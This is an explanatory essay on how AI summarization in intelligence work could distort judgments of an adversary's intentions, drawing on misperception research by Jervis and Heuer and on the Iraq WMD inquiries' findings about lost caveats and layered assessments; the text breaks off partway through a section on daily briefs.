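# AI summaries and the misreading of adversaries in international crises

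## What are AI summarization tools, and where do they enter a crisis briefing?

An AI summary is a shorter text that a large language model writes from one or more sources, such as intercepts, agent reports, news items or earlier assessments. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produces text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the words so far. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of writing. Intelligence agencies and armed forces now use the same kind of model, and often the same commercial products, to condense the information they collect and draft documents for their leaders.

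Those leaders mostly cannot check the result. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to gather information and interpret it for them. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so intelligence officers intercept calls, photograph missile sites and recruit people who can attend. The policymaker then receives a briefing, a short text or talk that explains what analysts judge the reports to mean. In a crisis, many reports arrive within hours and senior officials have minutes to read, so nearly everything they see summarizes something longer.

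### From intercept to briefing

An invented case makes the path easier to follow. Two states are in dispute over a strait, and one of them, the rival, is holding a naval exercise there. The other state's listening service records a telephone call between two of the rival's officers. Software turns the sound into text, and a translator or a translation model turns the text into the service's own language. Machine translation is already routine in this work, and it is the first point at which a model rewrites the evidence. If the rival's language has one word for "exercise" and "operation", the choice between them happens here. The service then issues its source report:

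> A naval supply officer told a colleague to have two fuel ships ready by the 14th. He said the exercise might run longer than planned. Comment: the officer handles fuel and has no known access to operational plans.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) gives a detailed public account of the steps that follow. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, produced it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra. The next step is triage, the daily sorting of new material. An analyst weighs each item against what is already known and decides whether it supports the current view, changes it or can wait. A model can rank the items, group them and reduce each to a line. The National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, wants this kind of help, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days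 or weeks to go much faster, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The workshop participants saw a real benefit in using models for triage, because a person who collates evidence by hand can miss the one item that contradicts the argument, and a model can get through far more text. They also saw a drawback, because analysts build their expertise partly by reading marginally relevant material, which a very precise filter removes. Such a filter might drop a call between two supply officers, for example.

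If it survives and the analyst decides that it matters enough for a new assessment, the analyst drafts one, typically a central argument resting on a few strong pieces of evidence. The draft opens with key judgments, short statements of the main conclusions, which may be all that a hurried reader reads. A model can write a first version of any of this. The draft then goes through two rounds of checking. In coordination, other teams and agencies make sure it conveys their current views correctly. In review, supervisors, managers and professional editors work on its logic and wording. SCSP found a good deal of human redundancy in the review process and thought automation could probably make it more efficient. That may be right, but redundancy also lets a second reader catch the first reader's mistakes.

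The finished assessment goes on a secure website or to a briefer, an officer assigned to one senior official. Here too, someone can paste the text into a chat tool and ask for a three-line summary. By then the telephone call may have been rewritten five times (translation, triage line, draft, edit, briefing), and a language model can now do or assist with each one. Agencies have not made public how often one model condenses text that another has already condensed.

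### Two ways to shorten a text

An extractive summarization program scores every sentence in the source, for instance by how closely it resembles the rest of the document, and copies out the highest scorers. Asked for one sentence from the report above, it would probably return the first, about two fuel ships by the 14th. The summary keeps the agency's wording but omits the neighbouring sentences, which in this case contain the reason the officer gave and the warning about how little he knows.

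Abstractive summarization writes new sentences. A model might turn the same report into "The rival's navy is preparing fuel ships for extended operations after the 14th." This reads better and covers more of the source, but it replaces a supply officer with the navy, an exercise with operations, and a possibility with something already under way. Each change is a paraphrase that a tired human editor could also have made, not a hallucination, in which a model states something that no source contains.

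Language models summarize abstractively unless a user tells them otherwise, so readers have to judge a summary's faithfulness separately from its fluency. Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary includes only what its sources support, with the same certainty and balance. The invented sentence gets the ships and the date nearly right but gets the certainty wrong.

### Retrieval and the knowledge cutoff

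A model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text it is given. Retrieval adds to that text. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. SCSP notes that this improves answers and makes the model less likely to infer something false from the word patterns in its training data.

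GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, already lets military users retrieve information from documents they supply, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, is also adding more than 50,000 defence policy documents from an older search tool.

Retrieval matters because a model's training data ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. If a new admiral took command of the rival's fleet in March, the training data of a model with a January cutoff won't include the change. Retrieval can supply it, but only if somebody filed a document about it and the search ranks that document high enough. Where the retrieved passages leave background unstated, the model fills it in from its older training data.

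### Confidence language

Analysts have standard terms for how likely a claim is and for how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Under the American analytic standard, "unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. Analysts grade the evidence and reasoning separately, as high, moderate or low confidence.

An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence that it is likely. An agency with several well-placed sources may hold with high confidence that an attack is unlikely. In the invented case, an analyst might write that the rival will likely extend its exercise, but with low confidence because the judgment rests on one call by an officer who does not see the plans. A decision-maker has grounds to act on the stated odds in the first case, but should look for more evidence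 in the second before taking any step with serious downsides.

American rules tell analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Abstractive summarization routinely merges sentences, so "likely" and "low confidence" can become "may", leaving the reader unable to tell whether "may" means low probability or weak evidence. Allied reporting can also confuse readers, because the British scale has different probability bands and its own term, "realistic possibility", for slightly less than even odds.

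### Why intentions are harder to summarize than capabilities

Capabilities are what a rival can do, and intentions are what it plans or wants to do. A satellite can photograph a fuel ship, but analysts have to infer the intentions behind it from words and acts that usually fit more than one explanation. Two fuel ships could be there for a longer exercise, a bluff or preparations for a blockade. The supply officer may not know their purpose. His government may not have decided, or may change its mind next week in response to the other side's actions. If it is planning a blockade, it has a strong reason to hide it.

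Estimates of capability are sometimes wrong too, so the contrast with judgments about intentions is one of degree. But the difference matters when a report is shortened. A summarizer can cut the words around "two fuel ships, ready by the 14th" with little loss. If it cuts the rival explanations, the condition on which the forecast depends, and the assessment of the source from a judgment about intentions, it removes much of the judgment.

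Good editing practice can have the same effect. SCSP reports that intelligence professionals do not want to give policymakers analysis that can be read in more than one way. Evidence about an adversary's intentions sometimes supports two readings. An analyst can say so clearly, but it takes an extra sentence or two, and those are the sentences most likely to be cut when someone asks for a shorter version.

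### How far use has gone

Summarization was among the first uses of generative AI that intelligence agencies allowed. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of publicly or commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", creative but prone to making things up. In the same year, SCSP found that American and Australian managers were wary of generative AI. Many had banned or severely limited it, and those who allowed it kept it to narrow tasks such as condensing documents.

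The CIA has since gone well beyond that. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, they are to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the agency's rules for sound analysis) and flag trends for people to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, but he also said the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to guarantee when the tools help draft key judgments. The tasks that Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, considers central to analysis include deciding between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing dissent to the surface, and a tool that helps word a key judgment influences all three.

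Ellis also disclosed that in 2025, when the CIA ran more than 300 AI projects, it used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no humans were involved. Neither outlet identifies the report's subject or readers, so it could have been anything from a trial run to a document that shaped a decision. Semafor also reports that the agency plans to put AI coworkers on all of its analytic platforms within two years.

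In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) spoke on 30 June of widespread AI adoption at the agency. He said the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, since no approach is risk-free. He too insisted that only people can decide which path to follow.

In the armed forces the numbers are much larger and say less about intelligence. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, when by its own account about 80,000 of its people were using generative AI. The published counts since then do not agree:

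| Date (2026) | Reported use of GenAI.mil | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1.3 million users | CDO Magazine |
| June | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | more than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

The June figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as quoted in DefenseScoop (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) gives a more careful September breakdown. If that breakdown is right, the June figure cannot be right about daily use. The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the headline number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later. The safest figure for how many people rely on the tool is half a million near-daily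 users, out of a workforce of about 3 million. None of the counts separates intelligence work from routine office tasks, which were a main purpose of the platform.

It opened on unclassified networks, but Harper reports plans to put the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks too. Other AI systems are already on classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon changing suppliers for classified work already under way. AI has also helped produce reports that prompted ship movements. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) traces a near-confrontation over a Chinese ship to one such report.

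There is little public information about the use of these tools outside the United States. By 2023, British analysts had a system called INDEX that searches government and external reports and can extract and summarize their main points. Semafor reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but did not specify the purpose.

### Three suspected errors

Models that condense evidence about a rival's intentions could make many errors, but three seem most likely, and human analysts are known to make all of them. Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons and weighs costs as we do. For example, an analyst might take a rival's fuel ships as a sign of a blockade because they would mean that in the analyst's own navy. A country label is a stock description of a state or leader, such as "irrational" or "expansionist", used in place of evidence about the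 case at hand. Carrying an old assessment forward means treating an earlier judgment as current fact, often without its original caveats.

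## How do governments come to misread an adversary?

Scholars described all three errors decades before language models were used to summarize telephone calls. Much of that work goes back to Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who combined diplomatic history with laboratory psychology. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed fourteen hypotheses about how states misjudge each other, which he developed into a book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He defines a state's intentions as how it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations. Such intentions are rarely a worked-out plan.

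Jervis rightly calls these claims hypotheses. He backs most of them with a few historical cases or an experiment, and he warns that psychological findings should be applied to organizations only with great care, because states are not individuals. Applying them to AI summaries is a further step, since the people in the experiments looked at playing cards and pictures, and nobody in the historical cases read machine-written text. Still, the research suggests that the most damaging changes to a source report would be omitting something, stating a guess as fact, changing the order, or adding a label. Each suggestion of that kind below is a guess that needs testing.

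### Seeing what one expects

Jervis argues that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, and that these also affect what they notice. Their theories have more influence when the evidence is more ambiguous and when decision-makers are more confident in them.

His main experimental support is a study by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to identify the trick cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had recognized one trick card, they spotted others much faster.

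A rival's intentions are harder to read than a card. Jervis compares the problem to looking at a ball with one eye closed. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina, and without other clues the viewer can't tell which it is. Such ambiguity is rare in eyesight but common in international politics, where the other side may also be trying to deceive. The report of two fuel ships in the invented dispute over a strait is ambiguous in the same way.

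For an official who already expects a blockade, the supply officer's remark in that report that the exercise might run longer than planned is like the red spade in the experiment, a detail that doesn't fit what the reader expects. If a model leaves the remark out of its summary, the official has no chance to notice it. The experiment also suggests that if a model plainly marks a detail as inconsistent with the current view, the reader might notice the next such detail sooner.

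A summary that changes how certain its source sounds could contribute to misreading in two ways. If it blurs "likely, with low confidence" into "may", it leaves more ambiguity, which on Jervis's account readers will resolve to fit their expectations. If it turns "might" into "is", readers have less to interpret and adopt the model's interpretation instead. An official who expects a blockade and reads that the rival "is preparing" for extended operations will take this as confirmation.

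Jervis doubts that wishful thinking, a common explanation for this kind of error, accounts for much of it. He argues that when people's hopes and expectations conflict, they usually interpret evidence to fit their expectations. In the 1960s, American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what they expected.

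### Beliefs formed early

Everyone must balance openness to new facts against loyalty to a theory that has worked. Jervis thinks that scholars and decision-makers more often err by being too closed to new facts. They also settle on a theory too soon. Bruner and Postman found that a guess tended to stick after minimal confirmation, and that nothing then seemed able to change some people's reports. In experiments on how people judge others, the psychologist Charles Dailey found that people who judged early had more trouble absorbing later facts than those who waited for all the facts. He suspected that the people who judged early were mistaking their own inferences for facts.

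The 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* treats such misreading as premature closure. According to The Cove's book review, the book argues that policy then stays stable because perceptions change slowly, people settle for an explanation that is good enough, and those most committed to the existing view resist rearranging the evidence to form a new one.

According to Jervis, an early belief survives contradictory information more easily when it arrives a piece at a time than all at once, because each piece is small enough to overlook, dismiss as unimportant, or treat as an exception. Suppose eight reports arrive over eight days, each slightly at odds with the blockade theory. An official who reads a separate one-line summary of each could explain them away in turn, but a single summary comparing all eight would make the conflict much harder to miss. An AI summary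 tool could therefore protect a mistaken belief or undermine it, depending on whether its users ask for a summary of each day's report or a comparison of several days' reports.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gives the best-known account of how an old estimate can keep a new one too close to it. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's own analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he explains anchoring: people start from a figure, often from an earlier analysis, adjust it for new information, and stop too soon. In an experiment he cites, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African, starting from figures that carried no information about the answer. Those told to start from 10 per cent gave an average estimate of 25 per cent, and those told to start from 65 per cent gave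 an average of 45 per cent.

An earlier intelligence assessment usually carries information, so an analyst has good reason to start from it, but that also makes it harder to abandon. If a model opens a summary with last month's estimate and puts this week's contrary intercept in the fourth sentence, the order alone might reduce how far the reader revises the estimate. If the summary also omits the estimate's date and original doubts, the reader has no reason to revise it further. Carrying an old assessment forward in this way is called layering. Human analysts also put their conclusions first, so a fair test would compare the model's ordering with theirs.

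### When a wrong reading is a reasonable one

Jervis argues that good analysts need their theories, because facts mean nothing without some theory to interpret them. A person who revised a well-supported theory at every awkward fact would never learn anything. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He thought this unreasonable, so he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other, and failed to recognize it as the planet Neptune. Jervis does not think we should be quick to condemn him, because scientists explain away odd observations every day and are usually right to do so.

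He takes the same view of the 1930s. Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence into his beliefs about Hitler instead of weighing each Nazi action with an open mind. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who sought a settlement with Germany, did much the same. Churchill's beliefs were correct, but his method was not noticeably better than Chamberlain's. At the time of a decision, the view that later proves wrong may even have more evidence behind it.

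Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why. In its simplest form:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a blockade at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, and a colleague puts it at 20 per cent, or 1 to 4. A report then arrives that is twice as probable if a blockade is coming as it is if none is coming. The first analyst should move to 8 to 1, about 89 per cent, and the second to 1 to 2, about 33 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree about what the rival intends.

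Researchers disagree about whether people revise their beliefs in this way. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) reviews research on the question in political science and psychology. Many classic studies held that people resist information that contradicts their views, but Gerber and Green found that later work tended to cast doubt on this. Their review concerns public opinion rather than cabinets in a crisis, but it is still a reason not to treat every stubborn official as biased.

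Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how evidence that fits their theory may fit another equally well, which is a mistake on any account. When German ships moved towards Norway in 1940, British and Norwegian officials took their course as proof of the Atlantic breakout they expected, though it fitted an invasion just as well. In the formula, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so their confidence should hardly have changed. A summary that reports only the favoured explanation would encourage this error, because the reader could not see that the evidence fitted another explanation equally well.

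Governments can also misread an adversary by counting the same evidence twice. Jervis observes that events often give less independent support to a belief than its holders realize. If an official starts from even odds of a blockade, one report with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability to 67 per cent. If he receives three AI summaries of that report, with no sign of their common origin, and treats them as three separate reports, he will arrive at 89 per cent. The model can cause this error just by omitting where the information came from, even if everything in the summaries is accurate.

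The fairer way to judge an AI summary is to compare it with its source reports and see what changed, rather than to look at whether the government using it read its rival correctly. A government may misread its rival because a good summary was based on misleading evidence, or may read the rival correctly by luck.

### What is already on the reader's mind

People interpret a message according to what is already on their minds when they read it. Psychologists call the part of memory that is active at a given moment the evoked set. Jervis remarks that the dark streets on his walk home look different after a spy film than after a comedy.

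A person's job has a similar influence. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting, production and other divisions the same hypothetical data and asked what would be best for the whole company. Their answers leaned heavily towards the concerns of their own departments. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis points out that nobody can say which group saw the pictures accurately. Training had made the advanced students readier to see violence, which would help in some situations and mislead in others.

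A reader can misread a message when he and the writer have different things in mind and each assumes the other shares his background. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington warned of "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but a general in Hawaii thought it meant sabotage. Jervis adds that people who have spent a long time on a decision tend to overestimate how clear their message about it will be, because they know what to look for.

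An AI summary reflects the preoccupations of whoever requested it, who may not be the person reading it. Imagine that a staff officer worried about a blockade asks a model for "signs of a blockade" in forty reports. In keeping with the request, the model puts fuel ships at the top and leaves out a delayed exercise. The officer knows why the summary is one-sided, but a minister who receives it without the request may think that the forty reports themselves point to a blockade. A human assistant could make the same selection, so studies would need to test whether summaries reach later readers with the original request attached, and whether those readers interpret them differently when they do.

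### Why rivals seem hostile, united and deliberate

Jervis proposes that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He offers less support for this than for the role of expectations. He says that leaders seem to have wrongly feared a major hostile act more often than they have been lulled by an aggressor, but he gives no count. His explanations are still plausible: parts of every bureaucracy regard suspicion as their duty, officials feel they are playing safe by assuming the worst, and people who don't see themselves as threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

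He also says that leaders should not necessarily correct for it, because they have to consider how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will attack, and being caught unprepared would do 50 units of harm, while a needless alarm would do 4. The expected harm of trust is 5 (10 per cent of 50) and that of suspicion is 3.6 (90 per cent of 4), so suspicion is the better choice. If the alarm could itself set off fighting, and so does 10 units of harm rather than 4, the expected harm of suspicion rises to 9 and trust becomes the better choice. Much of the argument about caution in a crisis is about how much harm a needless alarm would do.

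Rivals also look more centralized and disciplined than they are. An outside government sees the finished policy but little of the bargaining, misunderstanding and disobedience behind it. It then explains the policy as a single rational plan, even though its officials know that their own policies can't be explained that way. It may also assume that the rival's foreign ministry, which it hears from most, speaks for the entire government. Sometimes the ministry itself is badly informed, as German diplomats often were about Hitler's plans.

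Governments similarly misjudge the causes of a rival's actions. If a rival does what they want, they overestimate their own influence. If it does something they dislike, they usually look for causes inside the rival state and overlook that it may be reacting to them. When an action harms or threatens them, they tend to assume it was meant to. Governments with no hidden plans also tend to think their peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone.

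A summary could encourage all of this just by how it names the actors. The abstractive version of the strait report referred to the navy instead of a supply officer, and shortening it again might leave only the name of the country. With each step, the rival seems more like one person with one plan. Journalists and human analysts also use a capital city's name for a government, so a model trained on their prose may have learned to do the same.

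Leaving out the sequence of events could distort the picture just as much. If the rival extended its exercise two days after the other side sent a patrol through the strait, a summary that omitted the patrol would make the rival's response look like the first move. Every statement in the summary would be true, so checking each one against the source would find no error. The definition of faithfulness therefore has to include balance.

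### The rival as a copy of oneself, or as a type

Heuer traces mirror-imaging to gaps in what analysts know about a foreign government. In 1977 some American analysts dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they saw no enemy against whom South Africa would use a bomb. They were judging South Africa's need for a bomb by American standards, which helped them little in understanding what its leaders wanted.

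The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that Chamberlain wanted peace and supposed that Hitler must want it too, an error he attributed to Chamberlain's background in business and city politics. Jervis quotes this argument but also cites Donald Lammers, who showed that the views of many prominent British figures of the 1930s did not match their backgrounds in this way. It is easier to find mirror-imaging in a single quotation than to show that it caused a policy. Jervis makes a broader claim, that a leader may know the other side is an opponent and still fail to see that it is playing a different game.

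An AI summary would most likely introduce mirror-imaging when it states the purpose of a rival's actions. If it says that the rival is readying its fuel ships "to put pressure on" a neighbour, the model has supplied a motive, probably one that would make sense to the strategists whose writing it learned from. Omitting the officer's stated reason could have the same result, since readers will tend to supply their own.

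Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and see a rival as a stock enemy, quite unlike themselves. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1959 that leaders respond to their image of a situation rather than to the situation itself, and that their images of other nations include how friendly or hostile and how strong or weak each one is. Contrary evidence can fail to change such an image. Ole Holsti, a political scientist, studied the statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, and found that Dulles tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness, so that both Soviet hostility and Soviet restraint confirmed his image.

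Labeling a country "merely defensive" can be just as lazy as labeling it "expansionist." Jervis criticizes a group of cold war scholars, including Boulding to a lesser extent, for assuming with little or no evidence that the Soviet Union was a basically satisfied power acting out of fear.

Labels persist partly because they save effort. Heuer explains in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine or remember an example of it, a rule of thumb known as availability. He concedes that people need such shortcuts, but wants analysts to treat the use of this one as a warning sign. Famous aggressors come to mind easily. Jervis notes that Hitler's career does not change the probability that some other state today is bent on conquest, yet it makes leaders more likely to read ambiguous evidence that way. Leaders often make the comparison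 before they have analyzed the case carefully.

To cause such a misreading, a model would have to add an adjective or a historical parallel that the source report does not contain, or keep one from an earlier document after the reasons for it have disappeared. In terms of Bayes' rule, this label raises the reader's prior odds that the description is true, before the reader has seen any of the new evidence. If it appears in the first line, it might also affect how the reader interprets the rest of the summary.

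### Leaders and analysts look at different signs

The discussion so far has treated a government as a single reader, a simplification that Jervis warns against. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what information different people in a government rely on. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Her earlier article on the same cases, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

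Her explanation is "selective attention". Leaders give most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they meet, and filter it through their theories and needs. Intelligence organizations concentrate on the rival's military capabilities, which they have the staff and methods to count. She compared this with two other explanations, that observers infer intentions mainly from a rival's costly actions or from its military power. The evidence strongly supported selective attention and was mixed for the other two. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she concluded that leaders rely heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

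Yarhi-Milo studied only three cases, though the documentary record behind them is large. In both American cases, the intelligence judgments did not follow the views of the main policymakers, so the two groups seem to have assessed the rival separately. The separation is less clear in the British case, because the intelligence conclusions had some connection with Chamberlain's policy of appeasement. Her study also concerned beliefs about long-term intentions, whereas in a crisis attention narrows to particular questions and there may be no time for a meeting. Leaders could then depend more on written summaries than her cases suggest, or rely on an impression from a summit years earlier.

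If her account holds in a crisis, the same AI summary should affect some readers more than others. A wrong count of fuel ships, or a missing comparison with last year's exercise, would matter most to analysts, who build their judgments on such figures. A president might skip the figures. A summary of an intercepted conversation or a rival leader's speech would be more dangerous for a president if it kept one angry sentence and dropped the conciliatory paragraph around it, because the angry sentence would be concrete, personal and easy to remember.

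A summary might also have very little influence on a leader who has met the rival and trusts their own impression. This would limit the harm from a bad summary, but also the benefit of a good one that contradicted the leader's view. To find out which summaries sway which readers, researchers would have to give leaders and analysts the same set of summaries, with the figures altered in some versions and the quotations in others. Leaders would need to be included because a test on analysts alone could miss errors that influence them.

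## What part did summaries play in past intelligence failures?

After seriously misreading an adversary, a government may appoint an inquiry that can compare the source reports, the analysts' assessments and the briefings leaders read, and find where the error entered. Sometimes nobody had collected the crucial facts. Sometimes analysts had the facts but misread them because of a wrong assumption. And sometimes the facts, or the doubts about them, were on file, but people left them out when they shortened the reports or passed them on. Better summaries can prevent only the third kind of error. The test for each of the six cases below is therefore whether the government would still have erred if every summary had been perfectly faithful to its sources.

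People, not AI, wrote all the summaries in these cases. The sample is also skewed, because nobody holds an inquiry when a careless summary turns out to be right. The cases can show how summarizing contributes to a failure, but not how often it does.

### Iraq: from "suggests" to "has"

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the most authoritative kind of assessment they write together. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators later found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpile and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

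President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the error. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

Missing facts were a large part of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons programmes. After United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the CIA had no source of its own there reporting on the programmes, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*.

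Analysts' mistaken assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons was reasonable at first. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and after the 1991 war the agencies discovered that its nuclear programme had been far larger than they had thought. But analysts gradually stopped testing the assumption. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes and said they were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story for uranium centrifuges, even though the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA took years of fruitless searches by inspectors as a sign that the suspected mobile weapons plants were well hidden. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule, because finding nothing can raise the odds of a hidden programme only if finding something would lower them.

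The losses in condensing are easiest to follow in the case of Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer. He talked to a foreign intelligence service that refused to let Americans debrief him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service, circulated almost 100 of his reports about factories on wheels for making germ weapons. He had made them up. The commission quotes what officials wrote and said about Iraq's biological weapons over those years:

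| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National estimate | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which "we cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
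| October 2002 | National estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

In that time, three other people each supplied one report of mobile facilities, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, and another later recanted. Meanwhile, the reasons to doubt Curveball grew. A Pentagon officer on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he seemed hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the path that his trucks supposedly took. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, though still inclined to believe much of his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

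The October 2002 estimate included none of this. It attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and called Curveball "credible", apparently only in the sense that his descriptions were technically plausible. Most readers would take the word to mean that he was reliable.

It is hard to know how much difference the doubts about Curveball would have made. The CIA's biological weapons analysts had heard most of them and stayed convinced. When satellite images showed a wall that contradicted his account, they speculated that it had been put up temporarily to fool the satellites. Even a faithful summary would have told them little. But nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about Curveball's problems, though he was trying to strip questionable claims out of the speech he gave to the United Nations in February 2003. A CIA division chief who had heard from a foreign official that Curveball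 might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other sources. The intelligence estimate was the obvious place to report both one office's doubts about Curveball and another's knowledge that the case depended on him.

### Layering

The term "layering" became known through an inquiry by the Senate's intelligence committee. For its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the committee's staff read about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports, and later 30,000 more, to see whether the reports supported the conclusions. Until they finished, they ignored, as far as they could, what had come to light after the war. Their review was therefore close to an ideal test of whether the assessments were faithful to their sources. The committee concluded that the main judgments "either overstated, or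 were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

The committee also found that analysts had built assessments on earlier judgments "without carrying forward the uncertainties". It limited this finding to "a few significant instances", as transcribed by OnTheIssues, a website that collects political statements. The sentence about this practice in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* omits that limit. This is a small example of how easily a competent summary can lose a qualification.

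The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons is the clearest example of one inference resting on another. Iraq could not account for all the chemical weapons it had once declared, so analysts assumed it still had a stockpile. In the spring of 2002, satellite pictures showed activity at ammunition depots. Analysts took this to be the movement of chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had added much of the stockpile within the past year. According to the WMD Commission, a later review found that the activity was probably ordinary maintenance and supply work. The satellites had also begun photographing the depots more often, and analysts who didn't know this may have mistaken more pictures for more activity.

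When each inference rests on the one before, the chance that all of them are true falls with every layer. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the trucks carry chemical munitions and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that the stockpile has grown. The chance that both are true is 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). Adding a third inference at 80 per cent lowers the figure to about 45 per cent. The final conclusion might still be true for some other reason, so its full probability is somewhat higher. But an analyst who treats each earlier inference as settled will report 80 per cent for both the second and the third.

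Layering also happened across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme until Curveball's reports of biological weapons arrived. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones, so Curveball's invented story also ended up supporting the chemical weapons estimate.

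A summary that accurately reports only the latest assessment can't correct this, because it would repeat the 80 per cent figure. To correct it, the writer would also need the earlier documents and a reason to read them.

### The morning briefs and the front pages

Each day, the president received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles based largely on recent reporting. The WMD Commission judged that these briefs, and a companion version for a wider group of officials, had misled readers even more than the estimate had. It called them "more alarmist and less nuanced", although the underlying intelligence was much the same.

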